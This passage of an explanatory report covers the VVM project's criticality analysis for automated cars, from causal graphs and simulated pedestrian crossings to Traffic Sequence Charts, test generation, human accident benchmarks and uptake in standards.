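| Tyre temperature and pressure | Sensors in the car |
| Tyre type and wet grip rating | The marking on the tyre |
| Wheel slip and slip angle | The electronic stability control |
| Planned steering and acceleration | The car's planning software |
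| Forward speed | Satellite navigation |

Weather is not on the list because, according to the graph, the listed variables already block every confounding path through weather. The team therefore doesn't need to measure most of the 50 variables. But hardly any of the nine it does need would appear in a drone video, so the team would need instrumented cars.

It would also need a lot of driving. Dividing each of the nine variables into just three levels gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and a fully general estimate needs observations with both normal and reduced friction in each combination that occurs. Many combinations would be very rare. Engineers could reduce the amount of driving needed by assuming a physical formula for part of the graph, but they would then have to check that assumption too.

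The choice of adjustment set depends on the direction of the arrows. Wheel slip, for example, may be included only if friction does not affect it. But wheels slip more on ice under the same braking, so the influence plausibly runs in both directions. The graph cannot contain such a loop unless it represents successive moments in time, which Koopmann and colleagues leave for later. Two drivers who react to each other also create a loop, so the context excludes other vehicles, which is a serious gap for a project about city traffic.

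Koopmann and colleagues did not fill the graph with data, so the friction example has no estimated causal effect.

### From the graph to safety principles

Once data support a causal relation and the effect is large enough to matter, the analyst looks for variables that engineers can control and that strongly influence the phenomenon or its consequences. A safety principle can make the phenomenon rarer by acting on its causes. For reduced friction, Koopmann and colleagues suggest that the car should not operate when at least 10 millimetres of rain or snow fall per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. A car can also avoid roadworks by taking another route.

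Other principles weaken the effect once the phenomenon is present. If a child is playing near the lane, the car can plan a path further away before the child moves. It can also drive more slowly, signal what it will do next or use better sensors. A city can also redesign junctions.

Koopmann and colleagues prefer principles that address a particular phenomenon to general ones such as "always stay 5 metres from other road users". This rule reduces average criticality, but it does not help a car that skids alone on an icy bend, and it keeps the car needlessly far from parked vehicles. A developer also cannot use it to justify a claim that the car can handle ice.

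A graph can also show which measures would have little effect. In the larger example from Gansch and colleagues, dense traffic causes missed detections partly by hiding objects from one sensor and partly by disturbing another. The path through the second sensor alone accounts for 82 percent of the effect, and the path through occlusion alone for 2 percent. Reducing occlusion would therefore make dense traffic only slightly less dangerous.

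Koopmann and colleagues treat a ban on driving in certain weather as an intervention on the weather, which is not quite right. A car that stays parked in dim light avoids both the dim light and the snow that often accompanies it, but the light itself doesn't change. In the camera example, the miss rate falls from 5.5 to 5.0 percent when all dim objects are left out, but brightening those objects to the highest level would leave the overall rate at 5.5 percent. For a ban, the analyst should compare the drives that remain with all drives. The do-operator is the right tool for measures that change a variable while the car is driving.

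VVM developed safety principles on paper only. Neurohr and colleagues report that the team lacked the resources to derive and evaluate any in practice.

### One hundred thousand simulated crossings

The project tested the combined influence of several phenomena in 100,000 concrete scenarios of VVM's simulated pedestrian crossing, with different speeds and meeting points. The software chooses the starting positions so that the car and the pedestrian would meet if the car did not react. A simulated camera detects the pedestrian from the number of visible pixels, and the car then brakes to a full stop.

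The team varied three further factors and compared the most favourable fifth of each range with the least favourable:

| Factor | Simulated range | Favourable fifth | Unfavourable fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (distance from the crossing to the nearest parked vehicle) | 0–11 m | 8.8–11 m | 0–2.2 m |
| Coefficient of friction | 0–1 | 0.8–1.0 | 0–0.2 |
| Visibility in fog | 40–170 m | 144–170 m | 40–66 m |

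This gives eight groups, from all three factors favourable to all three unfavourable. With even sampling, each group contains about 800 scenarios, because a fifth of a fifth of a fifth is 0.8 percent.

Neurohr and colleagues found no highly critical scenarios when all three factors were favourable. Such scenarios appeared when one factor was unfavourable, and average criticality rose further with two and again with three. With occlusion, the critical cases clustered where both road users moved fast and the pedestrian came from the near side. Low friction produced a similar pattern with a sharper boundary between critical and uncritical cases. With poor visibility, the critical cases were scattered.

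The software set the three factors, so neither the weather nor the driver's habits could confound the comparison, and the result is causal within the simulation. How well it carries over to real streets depends on the models, which were simple. The pedestrian followed a fixed path at constant speed without looking. The car never steered around anyone, and it did not slow down in fog until it detected somebody. Real road users often adapt to poor conditions, which could make the effects smaller.

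The chosen ranges raise further doubts. Neurohr and colleagues describe a friction coefficient of 0.1 as an icy road and note that 0 does not occur in reality, so half of the low-friction band is more slippery than their example of ice. The visibility result is also puzzling. The thickest simulated fog still left 40 metres of visibility, and a car braking at 5 m/s² from the highest simulated speed of 30 km/h stops in about 7 metres. Braking distance alone therefore cannot explain why fog produced highly critical cases.

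The metric may partly explain this result. The comparison of the eight groups used MerLin, which VVM partners developed for settings such as junctions. MerLin measures how much the zones around road users overlap, using only positions and velocities and not whether the car can still brake. It therefore gave even a safely stopped car a critical value. Any factor that makes the car stop closer to the pedestrian can raise the MerLin value without causing a collision.

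Other metrics ranked the same 100,000 scenarios differently. All of them rated fast road users and a pedestrian from the near side as critical. The Evasion Threat Metrics, which combine the predicted minimum distance with the probability of injury, also gave high values to slow cars with fast pedestrians, unlike the COP metric. When the meeting point moved to the far side of the car, criticality fell sharply under COP but hardly changed under the Evasion Threat Metrics. The team could resolve some of these disagreements by counting collisions and measuring impact speeds in the same simulations.

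### Why simulation cannot check the graph

A simulator contains its programmers' assumptions about what causes what. If they made fog shorten the camera's range, the simulated data will show the same effect, whether or not it is real. In *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis* (2023), Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues therefore consider real-world data indispensable for checking a causal relation. Simulated data can show whether the simulator reproduces a relation that real data already support. Once they have checked this, engineers can use the simulator to try out safety principles without endangering anyone.

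The simulation has to be highly realistic. Speeds and other inputs need realistic distributions, road users have to react to one another, and sensor models have to be accurate in rain. A simulated cyclist at a pedestrian crossing should sometimes dismount and sometimes ride across, about as often as real cyclists do. Koopmann and colleagues note that no widely applicable measure exists for deciding when a simulation is valid enough. They suggest checking whether different adjustment sets for the same effect give the same answer. If they do not, the simulation is probably flawed, though the error could also be in the graph. Agreement would not prove that the simulation or the graph is correct.

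The project's plans for occlusion did not fully follow this order. In 2022, Galbas and colleagues proposed using a simulator to generate data for occlusion's causal relation, estimate the effects and test safety principles. A 2023 VVM poster, *Criticality Analysis with openPASS*, describes running an open-source traffic simulator many times while randomly changing the adjustment variables, to find out how occlusion affects the braking a car needs. The poster gives no effect sizes.

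In slides for the final event in November 2023, Neurohr and colleagues listed causal relations that the team had "modeled and plausibilized" as a source for hazard analysis. But in their longer report from the same year, they wrote that the team had built and checked causal relations, and calculated causal effects, for only a few examples. In 2025, Gansch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the causal analysis in VVM, still listed validation with data from a real system as future work.

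## How the results feed tests and the safety argument

To test a car against a phenomenon such as occlusion, engineers need simulator runs that contain it and a rule for deciding whether the car handled it. They can start before they have data for the phenomenon's causal graph, as long as they can state exactly which situations count as examples. VVM used Damm's graphical language, Traffic Sequence Charts, to specify those situations.

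### How a Traffic Sequence Chart works

A chart looks like a comic strip whose panels show traffic from above. The engineer first lists the kinds of objects, such as cars, cyclists and lanes, and chooses a symbol for each. Each panel shows a situation that must hold for some time, and the engineer joins panels in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel.

Every arrangement of symbols has a mathematical meaning. If a green car is drawn to the left of a white one, its right edge must have a smaller x-coordinate than the white car's left edge. The engineer adds a labelled line where a distance matters, because the size of the gap on the page has no meaning.

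Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues (2025), in *TSC2CARLA*, give a chart for a cyclist whom another vehicle hides at a junction. It has three rows that apply at the same time:

- In the top row, the automated car, the other vehicle and the cyclist all start before the junction and end up beyond it. Anything may happen in between.
- In the middle row, the other vehicle hides the cyclist from the automated car at one moment.
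- In the bottom row, the automated car drives at a constant 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.

Software translates the middle row into conditions on the gaps between the objects, measured along the two axes of a map:

gap_x(car, vehicle) = gap_y(car, vehicle) > 0 and gap_x(vehicle, cyclist) = gap_y(vehicle, cyclist) > 0

The three road users therefore stand one behind the other along 45-degree diagonals, which is much narrower than occlusion in general. If the vehicle hides the cyclist from the car only at an angle of 30 degrees, the chart doesn't cover the case, although the car still can't see the cyclist. A general formula for a blocked line of sight would multiply unknown positions by one another, which the tool can't handle because it accepts only linear constraints. Engineers would need more charts for the other angles, so even a complete list of phenomena would not guarantee a complete set of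 tests.

### Why Damm wants scenarios with formal semantics

A formal semantics is a mathematical rule that determines whether a stretch of traffic matches a chart. Damm and Galbas consider it necessary for checking coverage. To find out whether a catalogue covers a recorded near miss, an analyst has to determine whether any of its scenarios matches the recording. If the scenarios are described in ordinary language, two engineers can disagree about whether a cyclist "suddenly appears". Software can also generate traffic from the catalogue, so that an expert can look for unrealistic or missing events.

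Damm and Galbas also want the same verdict on every test platform. A manufacturer may test a car in two simulators and on a test track. If each platform uses its own program to decide what counts as a safe distance, one could pass the car and another fail it for identical behaviour. Damm and Galbas propose generating these programs, known as monitors, automatically from the charts, so that the same recorded trajectory receives the same verdict everywhere. The platforms may still produce different trajectories, for instance because one models wet brakes better, and formal semantics does not prevent this.

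A monitor needs a rule for what the car must do in every matching case, not just an example of good driving. In 2018 Damm and Galbas found the industry format OpenSCENARIO inadequate because it could describe only examples. Traffic Sequence Charts can express both rules and examples. The distinction comes from Live Sequence Charts, a language Damm and David Harel published in 2001.

### From chart to simulation

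The current tool chain turns a chart into test runs in five steps:

1. The engineer draws the chart in an editor.
2. A program translates the chart into a logical formula. It divides time into steps of, say, one second and states what must hold at each step, including physical limits on acceleration and steering.
3. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, finds positions and speeds for all road users.
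4. Software joins these positions with smooth curves, constructed so that the conditions also hold between the steps. It saves the road in the standard format OpenDRIVE and the movements in OpenSCENARIO.
5. A simulator runs the scenario. The software first deletes the automated car's trajectory except for its start and destination, so the car under test has to choose its own way.

In *Simulation of Abstract Scenarios* (2022), Becker, Koopmann, Damm and colleagues presented a prototype that converted charts into the two standard formats, and demonstrated it on a highway overtaking scenario. Neurohr and colleagues report that the tool still handled only highways when VVM ended, although the project was about city traffic. The team had drawn charts for city cases, including a junction with an ambulance sounding its siren, but the 100,000 simulated pedestrian crossings came from numerical ranges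 instead.

By 2025 Borchers and colleagues had extended the tool to city traffic and connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Damm is not among the authors. They ran into trouble getting the solver to produce varied scenarios. They requested 2,000 scenarios for each of four set-ups and compared three methods. The table shows how many of the scenarios found had distinct movements:

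| Scenario | New random seed | Blocking earlier solutions | Blocking earlier timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyclist, 11 steps | 5 of 2,000 | 102 of 2,000 | 122 of 192 |
| Hidden cyclist, 13 steps | 15 of 2,000 | 59 of 2,000 | 517 of 1,024 |
| Truck leaves the lane before roadworks | 23 of 2,000 | 85 of 2,000 | 379 of 400 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 9 of 2,000 | 73 of 2,000 | 1,536 of 2,000 |

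Changing the solver's random seed barely changed its answers. Forbidding earlier solutions helped only a little, because the solver could often just change a detail that did not affect anyone's movement. The third method forbids earlier timings of the panels, so the solver has to change, for example, when the occlusion happens. This gave far more variety, but the solver usually ran out of solutions before reaching 2,000.

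Borchers and colleagues could not calculate what percentage of a chart such a set covers. Even for two cars and two time steps, the formula divides the possible solutions into as many as 10²⁴ regions. After nine days the solver had found about 17 million solutions, and the size of the remainder was unknown. Formal semantics thus makes it possible to check whether a recording matches a chart, but not to measure how much of the chart a set of tests covers.

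They therefore measure diversity instead. If *d*ᵢ is the distance from scenario *i* to the most similar other scenario in a set of *n*, the quality of the set is

*Q* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ ln(1 + *n* × *d*ᵢ)

A duplicate scenario adds nothing to *Q*, while widely spaced scenarios raise it. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) followed up with four such measures and formal proofs of their properties in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*. These measures compare only how road users move, while the road, weather and set of road users stay fixed. A diverse set of scenarios can also miss the dangerous case, because a fraction of a second may separate a near miss from a collision.

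Engineers can avoid these difficulties by using numerical ranges, from which a computer draws thousands of scenarios in seconds. Neurohr and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 and concluded that abstract scenarios are harder to sample but easier to specify and better suited to monitoring. For example, if traffic can branch in two ways at each of 20 steps, one short constraint can describe over a million sequences of events.

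### Occlusion from hazard to test

The VVM team wants its results to support work under ISO 21448, a standard about dangers that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, for example because a camera cannot see through a van. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a circumstance that sets off unsafe behaviour in a particular system. VVM analysed occlusion for a whole class of cars, so a manufacturer has to define its own car and where it may drive before it can turn occlusion into a triggering condition such as "a parked van hides a child from the roof camera until the car is 12 metres away".

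Next, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, linking the condition to possible harm and assessing the risk. They may treat occlusion as a cause of a hazard or, if they relate it to a specific injury, as the hazard itself. Causal relations can help them trace the events that lead to the harm.

For this step Neurohr and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Birte Kramer, Damm and colleagues on identifying and quantifying hazardous scenarios, in connection with fault tree analysis. This method starts from a harmful event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian in 1 of 100 passes, the pedestrian steps out in 1 of 1,000, and the car detects a pedestrian too late in 1 of 10. If the three are independent, they coincide once in a million passes. But if the car is too late in half the cases where a van hides the pedestrian, they coincide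 once in 200,000. Engineers can use a causal graph to spot such a dependence before they multiply the probabilities.

The analysis should lead to a requirement on the car's behaviour. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop, so it can stop within 12 metres only at speeds up to about 31 km/h. The engineers could make this the speed limit for passing parked vans. General safety principles, much like the rules taught at driving school, can serve as a starting list for such requirements.

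Finally, engineers turn a chart of the situation into test cases and set pass criteria. In the example from Borchers and colleagues, the time to collision must never fall below one second, and the car must never need to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² to avoid a predicted collision. A third criterion concerns the time gap between road users whose paths cross. These thresholds are only examples, and passing is meaningful only to the extent that the metrics are.

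The car also chooses its own way, so it may turn off or stop before the hidden cyclist matters. Borchers and colleagues propose that a monitor should check whether each run still matches the chart and give the verdict "unknown" if it does not. Taken literally, this rule would penalise good driving in their own example. The chart prescribes a constant 45 km/h, so a car that brakes for the cyclist no longer matches it and cannot pass. To test the car's reaction, engineers have to leave it out of the chart.

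Neurohr and colleagues outline the steps from phenomenon to test but do not carry them out for a specific car. They say the project specified abstract scenarios and processed them automatically in only a few examples.

### Human accident risk as a benchmark

A test result also needs a standard of comparison. The VVM team proposes releasing an automated car only if its risk is lower than that of human drivers, and wants to compare the two within classes of scenarios defined by phenomena or combinations of them. The figures for human drivers come from the accident database GIDAS. For accidents that involve occlusion, crossing paths and a right-of-way violation together, human drivers have an estimated 14.7 accidents with serious or fatal injury per billion kilometres of urban driving, and 0.3 fatal accidents.

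Damm and Galbas would require automated vehicles to perform better than human drivers for common types of accident that cause severe injuries. They leave the size of the margin to discussion with public authorities.

The car's side of the comparison is largely missing. Neurohr and colleagues could point only to "first ideas" for calculating it. Road tests run into RAND's mileage problem again. A fleet would have to drive about 10 billion kilometres without a fatal accident of this combined type to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than 0.3 per billion kilometres.

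Simulation is faster, but the share of tests a car passes is not its probability of getting through real traffic safely. Suppose a car passes 990 of 1,000 generated scenarios. The solver picked these to satisfy a formula and to differ from one another, regardless of how often they occur. The ten it fails might be situations that the car encounters every day or once in a century. To calculate a risk, the manufacturer also needs to know how often its car will encounter each situation, how severe the resulting accidents would be, and how closely the simulated failures match real ones.

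### What a safety argument may claim

Without that calculation, the results can still support a more modest safety argument. For a phenomenon that has gone through the whole procedure, the VVM team thinks a developer may claim that engineers have:

- identified and formally defined the phenomenon, or the triggering conditions related to it, and analysed its causes
- taken it and its causal relation into account in the safety concept, for example in the hazard analysis
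- used both to specify how the car should behave
- derived test cases from abstract scenarios that contain the phenomenon
- used the associated criticality metric to set requirements for these tests
- documented the evidence and attached it to the argument.

All six claims are about work that engineers have done. They help an assessor find out whether the engineers overlooked a known danger, but they could all be true of a car that fails its tests.

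The team suggests claiming that a catalogue of phenomena is saturated, and explicitly declines to claim that it can be complete. A catalogue is saturated when further data and knowledge no longer reveal new, sufficiently strong associations with criticality that existing causal relations don't explain. Neurohr and colleagues believe that a claim of saturation can make a safety argument much more rigorous.

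Analysts could plot the number of relevant phenomena found against the amount of information examined to see whether the curve levels off. Neurohr and colleagues say that there "seems to be" such an effect, citing preliminary data from Hartjen and colleagues (2020). But those data concern driving manoeuvres, and the number of manoeuvres found may level off much sooner than the number of combinations of circumstances that make them dangerous.

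A flat curve can also hide many rare dangers. If 100 phenomena each occur once per billion kilometres, analysts would expect to encounter about one of them in 10 million kilometres of recordings. The curve would look almost flat even though about 99 were still missing.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount, because drone videos cannot show a slippery road or a sensor fault, however many are collected. Analysts can also reach saturation sooner by raising the threshold for a "sufficiently strong" association. A developer who claims saturation therefore has to state the sources, metrics and thresholds used.

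A well-supported claim may no longer hold after traffic changes. For example, if a new rule allows electric scooters in cycle lanes, cars will meet faster riders in places where the old recordings show none. Neurohr and colleagues name new vehicles and regulations as possible sources of unknown phenomena, and say that developers must keep monitoring and updating their information to maintain the claim.

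### Learning from cars on the road

Damm and Galbas had already planned for an incomplete catalogue in 2018. They expected that cars would meet risky situations after approval that nobody had predicted, and proposed replacing today's one-time approval with a permanent safety process. Each car would observe its own driving and report incidents and near misses to a database run by an independent public body. Analysts would combine the reports from many manufacturers, and all suitable cars would receive the resulting improvements as updates.

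Formal scenarios would help analysts investigate incidents. If an incident matches a scenario in the catalogue, the analyst can ask why a car that passed the tests still failed on the road. If it matches none, the analyst can add the missing scenario.

Every update would have to go through a proven safety process before release, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. Damm and Galbas note that without a common procedure, each manufacturer would carry the full liability for its updates, and they see this as a reason for the industry to agree on one.

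The proposal reduces the harm from an incomplete catalogue, but somebody still has to experience the first incident or near miss. Damm and Galbas expected regulations to require cars to store the surroundings they had perceived, but if a car failed to perceive a pedestrian, its record would omit the pedestrian. Investigators would then need raw sensor data or an outside witness. Pooling such data could also be difficult because, as Damm and Galbas acknowledge, perception and control involve manufacturers' key intellectual property.

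### Uptake in standards and industry

Parts of the method have entered international standards. Neurohr and colleagues report that Annex E of ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, covers deriving and structuring scenarios with criticality analysis. OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a standard from the organisation ASAM, adopted the team's definition of an abstract scenario and mentions the team's six-layer model of traffic.

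The OpenSCENARIO reference concerns how to describe scenarios, so a company can use the format without searching for phenomena or drawing a causal graph. The format also does not fully meet Damm's demand for formal semantics. Borchers and colleagues wrote that the standard only partly defines when a recorded course of events matches a scenario, and that the details were still unclear.

DLR continues to develop the method's tools. In *TSC toolchain for efficient scenario analysis (TSC2CARLA)*, DLR describes the software as based on criticality analysis and says that it worked with industry to collect the requirements for chart-based testing. DLR helped create the method, so its continued use is weaker evidence of demand than use by an unconnected manufacturer would be.

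Including a method in a standard makes it easier to cite and perhaps to require. Inclusion shows that experts found the method useful, but only accident data or comparative tests could show that cars developed with it are safer.

*Technische Risikoanalyse von softwarebasierten Funktionalitäten* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, does not include VVM's criticality analysis among its 15 methods, although it includes hazard analysis, fault trees and ISO 21448. It does have an entry called "CPA", but the similar name is a coincidence, not a sign that the industry has adopted VVM's method. CPA, or Criticality and Prioritization Analysis, draws on a 2018 model from the American standards institute NIST and sorts a car's software functions by how serious their failure would be. VVM's method looks for dangerous factors in traffic, including those that matter when all the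 software works as designed.
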